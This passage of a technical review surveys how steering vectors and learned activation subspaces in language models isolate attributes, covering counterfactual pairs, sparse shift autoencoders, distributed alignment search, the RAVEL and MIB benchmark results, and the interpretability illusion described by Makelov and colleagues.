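The shifts in token scores are evidence against the null-space explanation, under which they would be near zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the shifts were 27–53% smaller than when they replaced the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But replacing the vector removes the original as well as adding a new one, so it changes the activation by √2 times as much. If token scores moved in proportion to activations, that alone would make the shift from the addition 29% smaller. On Qwen, the shifts were 27–33% smaller, so the perpendicular vectors seem to have affected the output about as much as any others.

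The researchers also compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced never differed by more than a Cohen's d of 0.25. The scores would also be this close if neither vector had much effect at the strength tested.

The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that quite different vectors can produce similar scores for a trait. Steering can work even when the direction used is weak evidence of what the model represents. Interpretability papers do not always make such limits clear. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 of these papers and judged that about half could be read as overstating the evidence.

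### Whether equivalent directions have the same side effects

If two steering vectors differ only by a vector in the null space, they produce the same next-token scores and therefore the same immediate side effects. But two vectors that score equally on the target trait can have different side effects. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation controls how formal a model's replies are, the second controls their length, and the third has no effect. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5) and (1, 3, 0) all make replies equally formal, but the last one also makes them longer.

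Venkatesh and Kurapath scored only the trait they were steering, so they did not test whether their equivalent vectors had equivalent side effects. The large shifts in token scores suggest that the side effects differed. Other experiments show that side effects can differ even when target effects are similar. For example, Li and Kasneci's corrected vectors had about the same effect on the target traits as the originals but caused little or none of the safety loss. In all of Park and colleagues' experiments, including those on an image-and-text model, their alternative to adding a probe's vector changed the probabilities of unrelated words or labels less than adding the vector did.

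This freedom is useful for steering because a researcher who only needs control can choose, among vectors with the same target effect, the one that changes other behaviours least. Finding that vector requires either measuring the other behaviours or getting better information about the target attribute.

### How counterfactual pairs separate attributes

The null-space argument is based only on a model's outputs, but a researcher with access to the model can also read its activations. If two inputs differ only in formality, the difference between their activations shows the direction in which they move when formality changes. The researcher can use this direction to choose among vectors that have the same effect on the output.

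Suppose that in pair i the target attribute moves the activation by a, and another attribute, which moves it by b per unit, changes by t_i. Then

h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i⁻) = a + t_i b + e_i

where e_i covers everything else that differs. Averaging over the pairs gives a plus b times the average of t_i, plus the average of e_i. The direction is free of the second attribute if the average of t_i is zero. In the example with formality and length, it was not zero, because formal replies were usually longer.

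Researchers can isolate the direction of one attribute by changing that attribute in the input while holding the other fixed. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) does this with templates. For emotion, a language model supplies 100 subjects, and the template turns each subject into a pair such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Fel and colleagues similarly held the bird fixed by using pictures of each bird on both backgrounds.

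The other option is to balance the pairs so that the second attribute changes equally often in each direction. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) shows that when the prompts for youth mention women and those for old age mention men, steering a picture toward old age also changes the person's gender. Part of the paper's remedy is to ask a language model for balanced pairs.

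Balance also explains why imperfect pairs can still give a good direction. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue that if the pairs are diverse, incidental differences cancel in the average and leave a vector parallel to the target concept. The error from independent differences shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so averaging 100 pairs reduces it to a tenth of the error in a single pair. But a consistent difference remains however many pairs are averaged. If the formal text is one unit longer in 30% of pairs and equally long in the rest, the average contains 0.3b.

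The paper belongs to causal representation learning, which studies when data are enough to identify the hidden factors behind them. Its main theorem is about datasets selected for particular concepts, such as pictures of dark red objects, rather than pairs. To identify n concepts, up to shifts and scaling, a researcher typically needs n + 2 datasets, one general and n + 1 selected. For any two concepts, at least one dataset must be selected for the first but not the second. Identifying five concepts therefore takes about seven datasets, even if the data depend on 1,000 hidden factors, whereas recovering all the factors would take about 1,000.

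Results on synthetic data with two to four concepts agreed well with the theorem. The experiment on a language model did not test it, because Rajendran and colleagues assumed that LLaMA 7B already represents truth linearly. They steered the model toward true answers with a difference in means from pairs of true and false responses, and with a "steering matrix" that gives more weight to pairs resembling the current question. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 25.7% to 28.8% with the difference in means and to 29.5% with the steering matrix. The steering matrix also changed the model's output probabilities more, with a KL divergence of 0.41 compared with 0.27. Steering along a probe's weights gave a KL divergence of only 0.06, but accuracy reached only 27.0%. Because the methods differed in accuracy, we cannot tell from these figures which has the smallest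 side effects for the same gain.

### Estimating a concept subspace and testing it

Averaging gives a direction even when the attribute has no consistent one. *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes a procedure that can reject such a direction. It is meant for social scientists who want to know, for instance, how the respectful tone of a message affects its readers when everything else stays the same. The paper contains no experiments.

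The first stage estimates a subspace from m minimal pairs, which are edited to differ mainly in the concept:

1. Compute the difference in activation Δh_j for each pair.
2. Form the matrix (1/m) Σ_j Δh_j Δh_jᵀ and find its eigenvectors, the directions that account for most of the differences.
3. Keep the top k, usually between 1 and 10, as the columns of a matrix U.
4. Split any activation into h = Uz + r, where z = Uᵀh holds its coordinates inside the subspace and r is the remainder.

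Four groups of diagnostics then test whether the subspace is usable:

- **Low rank:** a few directions should account for most of the differences. With eigenvalues λ_i, the share is the sum of the top k divided by the sum of them all.
- **Stability:** separate halves of the pairs, or pairs from different domains, should give subspaces with small angles between them.
- **Alignment:** movement along the leading direction should match ratings of the concept, so that the more respectful text in each pair usually has the higher coordinate.
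- **Entanglement:** the coordinates should not track length, sentiment, topic or other concepts.

The verdict is "clean", "noisy" or "no subspace". In the last case, the researcher should not claim to have isolated the concept. Sood gives no numerical thresholds for telling the three apart.

The second stage restricts steering to the subspace. The general form is

S(h) = h + UBUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is an average activation and B is a k-by-k matrix that sets how the coordinates change. A simpler form, S(h) = h + Uγ, adds fixed amounts γ to them. Both leave r unchanged. Another part of this stage estimates how the coordinates affect an outcome such as readers' responses.

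Leaving r unchanged does not guarantee that other behaviours stay the same. Any steering vector satisfies the restriction if U consists of that vector alone, so if the vector mixes respect with length, length is inside the subspace and changes too. Later layers can also turn a change in z into a change in other behaviours, as Sood acknowledges. Protection against side effects therefore has to come from the diagnostics.

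These diagnostics can miss an unintended attribute that changes by the same amount in every pair. Pairs in which every respectful text is also longer can pass the tests for low rank, stability and alignment. The entanglement test checks whether the change in length correlates with the change in coordinates across pairs, but if every respectful text is exactly ten words longer, the change in length is constant and cannot correlate with anything. Checking whether the average change in length is zero would catch this case, but such a check only works for attributes that someone thought to measure.

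Existing studies offer some support for the first two diagnostics. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. It also found that seven types of prompt often produced vectors pointing in different directions, and that no type was clearly best. Stability across subsets of similar prompts may therefore be weak evidence of stability across formats.

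### Learning from pairs that differ in several attributes

Pairs of inputs that differ in one known attribute take a lot of work to collect. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate attributes using pairs that differ in several, without labels for which ones changed.

Their method assumes that activations are a linear function of concepts, so the difference between two activations is δ = As. The vector s records how much each concept changed, and each column of A is the direction of one concept. An encoder r estimates the changes from δ, and a decoder q rebuilds δ from the estimate. Training minimises the average of

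‖δ − q(r(δ))‖²

while limiting how many estimated changes are nonzero on average. In practice, it limits the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimise. Each column of the trained decoder then serves as a steering vector. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do the same with whole activations, which contain far more concepts than the difference between two texts.

The limit on the number of changes separates the concepts. Suppose a third of the pairs change only formality, a third only length and a third both, so that 1.33 concepts change on average. Another solution could fit the differences perfectly with one coordinate for formality and another for the sum of formality and length. A pair that changes only formality would then have two nonzero coordinates instead of one, and the average would rise to 1.67. Training with a limit of 1.33 excludes this solution.

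The theorem states that the method recovers every concept's direction, except for order and scale, under these assumptions:

- Activations are linear in the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent, so there cannot be more of them than coordinates.
- The changes are diverse enough to span all combinations of those concepts.
- For every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed between them change all the others.
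- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The fourth assumption allows every pair to change several concepts. With three concepts, it is enough if some pairs change the first two, some the last two, and some the first and third. With only two concepts, some pairs must change only the first and others only the second. The fifth assumption rules out changes that cancel exactly. If length fell by exactly one unit whenever formality rose by one, the two changes would sum to zero in every pair that changed both, and a solution that mixed the two concepts would be as sparse as the true one. The theorem also requires the correct limit on the number of changes and the correct number of concepts, neither of which is known for ordinary text.

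The experiments used the final layer of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The first four datasets below consist of word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". The scores are for Gemma and show the average correlation between the learned coordinates and the true labels, where 1 means perfect recovery.

| What changes between the texts | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe, trained with labels |
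|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Language, gender or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French or to German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender in biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The new method beat the other unsupervised ones on Gemma, but a probe trained with labels did better on the more realistic texts in the last four rows. The new method's large advantage on French and German nearly disappeared on Pythia, where it scored 0.71 and an existing sparse autoencoder scored 0.70. Only the dataset with language and gender had pairs in which two attributes could change at once, and a third of its pairs changed each attribute alone. These attributes also have two values each, so their changes do not meet the theorem's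 continuity assumption, and the theorem does not strictly cover this dataset, which is the main test of what the method was designed to do.

Joshi and colleagues tested isolation more directly on held-out pairs that differed in one concept. For each pair, they compared the effect of the learned vector with the actual change in the activation. The new method generally matched the actual change most closely, and its advantage was largest on the datasets that combined language with gender or French with German. Its language vector, when learned from words for occupations, also transferred better to words for household objects.

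Steering could improve even when recovery got worse. When the autoencoder had more coordinates than there were concepts, its recovery scores on the word pairs fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, but its steering vectors matched the held-out changes more closely.

None of these tests measured side effects on what the model writes. In one demonstration, adding the gender vector while Gemma continued sentences about professions produced more female pronouns. In the paper's samples for the prompt "The CEO of the tech startup announced", the CEO leaves the job in 9 of the 12 steered continuations and none of the 3 unsteered ones. Grammar may explain part of this, since "resignation" is a natural word after "announced her". Steering toward "his" could have the same effect, but the samples don't include that comparison. Even a vector that isolates gender in the activations can change the story,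 because the pronoun affects which words follow it.

### When the pairs themselves are flawed

Templates such as "a chef is happy" are so simple that one attribute can change while everything else stays fixed, which is seldom possible in ordinary text. One of Venkatesh and Kurapath's formality pairs contrasts a professional email summarising quarterly performance with a text to a friend about how the quarter went, so the two prompts also differ in audience and medium. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists other differences common in such data, including length, syntax, answer format and task framing.

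Another weakness of simple pairs is that they show the attribute in only one setting. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examined vectors for corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction. These vectors were computed from questions addressed to an AI, and the paper warns that they may also contain features related to computer science and language models.

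Sometimes the way researchers choose the two sets creates the confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. When the models failed on contradictory sentences, they nearly always answered "entailment". A vector computed from successes and failures on these questions therefore captures a preference for one label over the other rather than better reasoning. Steering with a principal component from the same data reduced accuracy on entailment questions to 44.2%. Possible remedies include balancing the two classes and swapping the labels in the prompt.

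Balancing does not always solve the problem. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) used multiple-choice pairs in which the desired answer was equally often A and B, so the letter cancelled in the average. The vectors still worked better for one letter than the other. For corrigibility they worked better when the desired answer was B, and for one dataset on self-awareness when it was A.

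Language models can write pairs easily but add errors of their own. *RATE* (2024), which presents a method for explaining the models that score replies during training, found that a language model asked to rewrite a question often answered it instead. Some texts also lack the attribute being changed. When the model changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the result described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". *RATE* therefore kept only datasets in which the attribute was consistently well defined.

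Discarding the pairs that disagree with the rest is also risky. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) grouped pairs of instructions by the similarity of the directions they produced and dropped the minority group. In some cases, the dropped pairs had diluted the concept and made the text incoherent. But for one concept on Gemma 3 27B, dropping the minority group lowered the steering score by 1.34, because the unusual pairs had added useful variety. If most of the pairs share the same confound, the ones that disagree may also be the only ones without it.

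## Learning an attribute's subspace by swapping activations

Averaging over counterfactual pairs gives a direction without using the model's output, so researchers find out only afterwards what editing along it does. Distributed alignment search (DAS) includes this test in training. It swaps part of an activation between two inputs, checks whether the output changes as it should, and adjusts the directions to improve the result. Multi-task DAS extends this method by also checking that other attributes stay the same, so its training penalises side effects directly.

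### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. To learn a subspace for one attribute, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R. Multiplying an activation by R rotates it, which mixes the coordinates without losing any information.
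3. Run the model on a base input and a source input, and rotate both activations.
4. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base activation with those of the source activation.
5. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the model finish.
6. Compare the output with the answer that the swap should produce. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer.
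7. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and repeat with other pairs.

The first k rows of R span the learned subspace and are the columns of P in the interchange formula. The other rows don't affect the swap, so later versions save computation by learning only those k rows. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the expected answer.

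A small network from the paper shows why the rotation matters. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Copying the value of the first input from source to base should change the answer to "true". But copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If we first rotate the activations by 20 degrees in the opposite direction, the first coordinate equals x₁. Swapping that coordinate and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer becomes "true".

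Geiger and colleagues then tested DAS on a network trained to compare two pairs of objects. The network answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They looked for one subspace that records whether the first pair matches and another that records whether the second does. On the training data, DAS reached 100% accuracy in its best setting, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

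A second experiment shows that a subspace can score perfectly without isolating the intended attribute. The researchers used BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for whether the first word entails the second, again with 100% accuracy. But a further rotation split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word. The subspace held the identities of the two words, from which the model could work out the entailment, so swapping it could also change other answers that depend on those words.

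Later versions automate some of the choices in step 1. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city" as input and selects both the token positions and the subspace.

### Scoring the change and what it leaves alone

The RAVEL benchmark, from which the example of Paris and Tokyo comes, specifies a correct answer for every attribute after a swap. Suppose a researcher swaps the continent part of Tokyo's activation into Paris's:

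| Prompt in the base run | Correct answer after the swap | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Asia | Cause |
| People in Paris speak | French | Isolation |
| Paris is in the country of | France | Isolation |

The last row is another case in which the benchmark penalises a consistent answer. Huang and colleagues compute three scores:

- **Cause** is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute.
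- **Isolation** is how often the other attributes keep their original values, on average.
- **Disentangle** is the average of Cause and Isolation.

An edit that does nothing gets a Disentangle score of about 50, because its Isolation is close to 100 and its Cause is close to 0. A score in the fifties is therefore only a small improvement over making no edit.

Isolation can also hide a large side effect on one attribute. Cities have six attributes in RAVEL, so each Isolation score is an average over the other five. A score of 80 could mean that each of the five changes in 20% of cases, or that one always changes and the other four never do.

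### Adding the other attributes to the loss

Plain DAS trains only on prompts like the first in the table. It has no reason to avoid directions that also change the language, and may even favour them if they make "Asia" slightly more likely. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced, adds a term for each of the m other attributes:

loss = −log P(new value of the target) − (1/m) Σ_j log P(old value of attribute j)

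Each probability comes from its own swap, with a prompt that asks about the attribute in question. The following example compares two possible subspaces for the continent, with language as the only other attribute in the loss:

| Subspace | P(Asia) | P(French) | Plain DAS loss | Multi-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Plain DAS selects the first subspace, where a swap usually changes the language as well as the continent. Multi-task DAS selects the second, where a swap is slightly worse at changing the continent but nearly always preserves the language.

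The loss protects only the attributes included in it. If population isn't included, nothing in training discourages a subspace that also changes the population of Paris. The Isolation score would not reveal this, because RAVEL tests the same attributes that multi-task DAS trains on. A high score shows that the protection extends to new cities or new prompts, but it doesn't measure effects on unlisted attributes. Adding attributes to the loss protects more of them, but the factor 1/m gives each one less weight.

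Plain DAS can change attributes that its loss leaves out. For new cities in Llama 2 7B, it changed them about half the time, giving it an Isolation score of 51, compared with 90 for multi-task DAS.

### The first results on RAVEL

Huang and colleagues' 2024 comparison on Llama 2 7B is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still the most detailed breakdown of the gains and losses from multi-task training. It covered 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The researchers kept the entities and prompts on which the model was most accurate, and edited the activation at the last token of the entity's name.

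They tested each method on familiar prompts with new entities and on new prompts with familiar entities. The table shows the average Disentangle scores.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
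| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task mask over neurons | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute. The masks select individual neurons by the effect of swapping their activations. A classifier selects the principal components and autoencoder features that best predict the attribute.

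None of the methods that chose directions by decoding did much better than an edit that does nothing. Poor decoding cannot explain this, because ordinary linear probes predicted every attribute with 99–100% accuracy on new prompts about familiar entities, although these probes may have memorised each entity. Methods trained on the results of swaps did better on average, and multi-task DAS was the best of them.

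Its advantage came entirely from isolation. The next table shows the scores on new entities.

| Entities | DAS: Cause | DAS: Isolation | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 73 | 51 | 57 | 90 |
| Nobel laureates | 37 | 74 | 34 | 88 |
| Verbs | 52 | 51 | 9 | 90 |
| Physical objects | 38 | 84 | 34 | 88 |
| Occupations | 39 | 65 | 29 | 83 |

Multi-task training reduced Cause for every type of entity. For cities the tradeoff was good, because Isolation rose by 39 points while Cause fell by 16. For verbs, the edit almost stopped working. It changed the past tense in only 1% of cases, but its Disentangle score across the verb attributes was still about 50 because it changed almost nothing. Past tenses may be especially hard because each verb has its own, so the training data never contain the answers needed for new verbs.

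Some pairs of city attributes were hard to separate. Swapping the country subspace tended to change the language, and swapping the latitude subspace tended to change the longitude. Multi-task DAS could not isolate these attributes either, although it separated language from continent. All five methods that trained with labels had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than any one method.

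Some of the overlap between attributes may come from the form of their answers rather than from correlation in the world. Latitude and longitude are both given in degrees, so the model may use some of the same directions to produce them, even though Huang and colleagues describe them as much less correlated than a city's country and language. With plain DAS, swapping the continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. One likely reason is that many time zone names begin with the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai".

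The results also depended on the layer at which the researchers intervened. Multi-task DAS could already change a city's country fairly often at layer 8, but the Isolation score for country rose from about 50 to 80 between layers 8 and 16. Intervening at an early layer may therefore change the intended attribute but also change others.

The researchers tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, out of the model's 4,096, and for most attributes one of the larger sizes had the best Disentangle score. Swapping activations in such a large subspace is very different from adding a single steering vector, which changes activations along only one direction.

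### Later benchmarks

*MIB* repeated the test in 2025 with newer models, using the continent, country and language of cities. Half of its prompts are about the attribute the edit should change and half are about another attribute, so an edit that does nothing again scores at least 50%. DAS was trained to maximise the same score, so it was effectively a form of multi-task DAS. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each method's best layer.

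| Method | Gemma-2-2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Mask over principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Whole-state patching | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

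DAS did best on all three attributes in both models, but its scores for country and language leave a lot of room for improvement. If the edit never disturbed another attribute, a score of 64 would mean it changed the country in only 28% of cases. DAS still leads on this test. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (November 2026) reports that its new method scored below DAS on every attribute in both models, though above nearly all the other published methods.

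DAS separated other variables more successfully. In *MIB*'s simple multiple-choice questions, one subspace should carry the right answer's position in the list and another its letter. At the best layers of Gemma-2-2B, the swaps produced the expected answer 93% of the time for position and 97% for letter. The weaker results on cities therefore don't reflect a general inability of DAS to separate related variables.

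Sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons in *MIB*, but some designs isolate attributes better than others. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and ran eight tests on them, including RAVEL. For each attribute, they learned which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris. At the usual levels of sparsity, the best design on RAVEL was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together. It reconstructed activations less accurately than some of the others, so accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to how well an autoencoder isolates attributes.

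RAVEL scores were also higher when more than about 400 features were active at once, compared with the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one feature, so copying that feature changes all of them. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which varies the number of active features with the complexity of the text, reports a Disentangle score of 62 on the same test. This was higher than the Matryoshka design's score at similar sparsity, but only 12 points above the score for doing nothing.

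### Finding the inputs on which a subspace works

An average score doesn't show whether a swap works moderately well everywhere or perfectly on some inputs and never on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find out:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Learn a subspace with DAS or another method.
3. Swap it between every two inputs, in both directions, and link the two if both swaps give the expected answer.
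4. Look for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible links are present.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

In one test, a small GPT-2 model learned to answer "true" if A and B both hold or if C holds. At one position, DAS found a direction that seemed to carry the answer, with 78% accuracy. Judging by the groups of inputs, the direction probably carried C instead. One group contained the inputs where A and B were not both true. The answer for those inputs depends only on C, so a direction that tracked C alone could still have looked like a fairly good direction for the answer.

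The researchers then applied multi-task DAS to the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on held-out data was only 14.3%, even though they had sampled training pairs about language five times as often as pairs about other attributes. About 10% of the possible links were present. Two clear groups emerged, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities. Accuracy within these groups was about 98%, but swaps between cities with different languages mostly failed.

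The high accuracy inside these groups is weak evidence that an edit can change the language. If people in both cities speak Spanish, the correct answer is "Spanish" before and after the swap, so an edit that does nothing would also pass. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that multi-task DAS protected the other attributes by losing much of the information about language. Similarly, in the 2024 results for new prompts in Llama 2 7B, multi-task DAS had an Isolation score of 90 for language, but its Cause score was only 20, compared with 54 for plain DAS.

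*MIB*'s score of 70 for language on the same Llama model is not directly comparable to the 14.3%. By design, half of *MIB*'s prompts test something the edit should leave alone, so a score of 70 is possible even if only 40% of the intended changes succeed. Differences in training and prompts may explain the rest of the gap. Anyone using a learned subspace for steering should therefore look at Cause and Isolation separately, and should calculate Cause only from pairs where the target value differs.

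The groups could also help limit an edit to inputs where it works. For the language subspace, a classifier using autoencoder features predicted the group of a new input with 90% accuracy. The procedure was more useful in a test on Gemma-2-2B, where the model had to find one of ten people in a prompt. Whole-state patching worked well when the person was near the beginning or at the end of the list, but poorly when the person was in the middle. A classifier selected new inputs on which 98% of the swaps succeeded.

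### What steering, erasure and DAS each show

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied steering, erasure and DAS to the difference between correct and incorrect answers. They argue that only DAS limits the number of dimensions involved, although studies often present all three together as evidence that an attribute occupies a small causal subspace.

Steering Qwen2-7B toward correctness by adding a probe's direction to its activations lowered its error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and steering it away from correctness raised the rate to 61%. Adding random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The probe's direction can therefore influence the answers, but other directions might too.

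In the erasure test, the researchers removed the correctness direction from the activations of five models, and a classifier could then no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This result also leaves the number of dimensions open, because removing a single direction can stop every linear classifier from detecting an attribute with two values, even if the model uses eight dimensions for it. The researchers describe the subspace as necessary for detection, which is a weaker finding than showing that the model needs it to answer correctly. Showing that would require measuring the model's answers after the removal.

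The DAS subspaces came in nine sizes, from 1 to 32 dimensions. Each was trained so that swapping its activations between a correct and an incorrect answer would reverse the prediction. The scores below measure how well correct and incorrect answers can be told apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Best number of dimensions | Score at the best size | Score with 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
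| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

Cho, Wu and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in these models. They could estimate the number of dimensions only by comparing subspaces of different sizes, since steering and erasure both work with one direction whatever the true number. But the evidence is modest, because the scores fell by only 1 to 3 points at 32 dimensions and measure detection rather than how often a swap changed what the model wrote. The researchers also tested each model at only one layer, on the dataset used for training, so a different kind of question might involve other directions.

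Five dimensions is far fewer than the 512 or 2,048 that often worked best for RAVEL. The number of possible values may explain part of the difference. One direction can separate correct from incorrect, but the cities in RAVEL cover 158 countries and 159 languages, and a subspace for either attribute has to hold enough information to tell the values apart.

A small subspace doesn't guarantee few side effects either, because even a single direction can change several behaviours. The study of correctness didn't measure how any of the three methods affected other behaviours.

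### What DAS requires and when it can fail

Training DAS requires the correct output for every swap. These outputs are easy to get for continents because a database lists them. They are much harder to get for initiative or empathy, because nobody can say exactly how a reply should read after its empathy has been replaced with another reply's. A researcher could train on a judge model's scores instead, but would then depend on those scores being accurate.

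The tests also use very short answers. *MIB*'s version of RAVEL checks only two generated tokens, so an edit could pass even if the model names the right country and then produces nonsense. Both benchmarks exclude questions that the model gets wrong without an edit, and both take the new value from a second input. For ordinary steering, a researcher would instead have to choose a fixed value for the k coordinates, which might have different side effects from a swap. Training on the output can also find a subspace that changes the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

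The model may have no separate subspace for the attribute. *MIB* looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. The best DAS accuracy was 35% on Gemma-2-2B, which is no better than chance, and 65% on Llama-3.1-8B. The models may not carry a one as people do, or they may store this variable in a form that no linear subspace captures. Country and language may likewise have no separate subspaces in Llama 2 7B.

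## When a learned subspace has effects the model would not produce

DAS selects directions by their effect on the output, so it can find one that produces the expected answer through a mechanism the unedited model doesn't use. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. The effect of patching the whole state at the same location is a useful baseline.

### How a swap can switch on an unused direction

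Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for one input and −1 for another, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output, but is 0 for every input. So neither coordinate carries information about the input to the output.

Now swap the component along (1, 1)/√2 from (1, 0) into (−1, 0). The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its projection onto this direction is (1, 1). The edited activation is therefore

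(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has on an ordinary input, and the output changes. Copying the whole activation would give (1, 0), so the second coordinate would stay at 0 and the output would not change.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an interpretability illusion in which intervening on a learned subspace produces effects the model would not produce itself. The learned direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between inputs but cannot affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but hardly differs between inputs. During the intervention, the variation in the disconnected part activates the dormant part.

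Feed-forward blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each block computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

### The evidence from GPT-2 and the reply

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a task where GPT-2 Small has to finish a sentence with the right name. For example, if the sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and John gave some milk to someone, the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. The feed-forward block at layer 8, between these two groups of heads, seemed to contribute very little.

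The researchers used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one inside that block and one in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped activations along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much the swaps reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds, and how often they made it choose the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

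| Part swapped | Feed-forward block: reduction | Feed-forward block: wrong name | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The test sentences had new names, places and templates, so overfitting to particular sentences cannot explain this. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

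The residual-stream direction did not depend in this way on a disconnected part, which here means the directions ignored by three of the heads that copy the name. Makelov and colleagues consider this direction faithful to the model's computation. They also consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion, because every update at a token position must pass through it.

They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the model's answer about a fact, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or copied the block's whole activation. This may explain why methods that edit a fact in a model's weights can succeed at layers that don't seem to store it.

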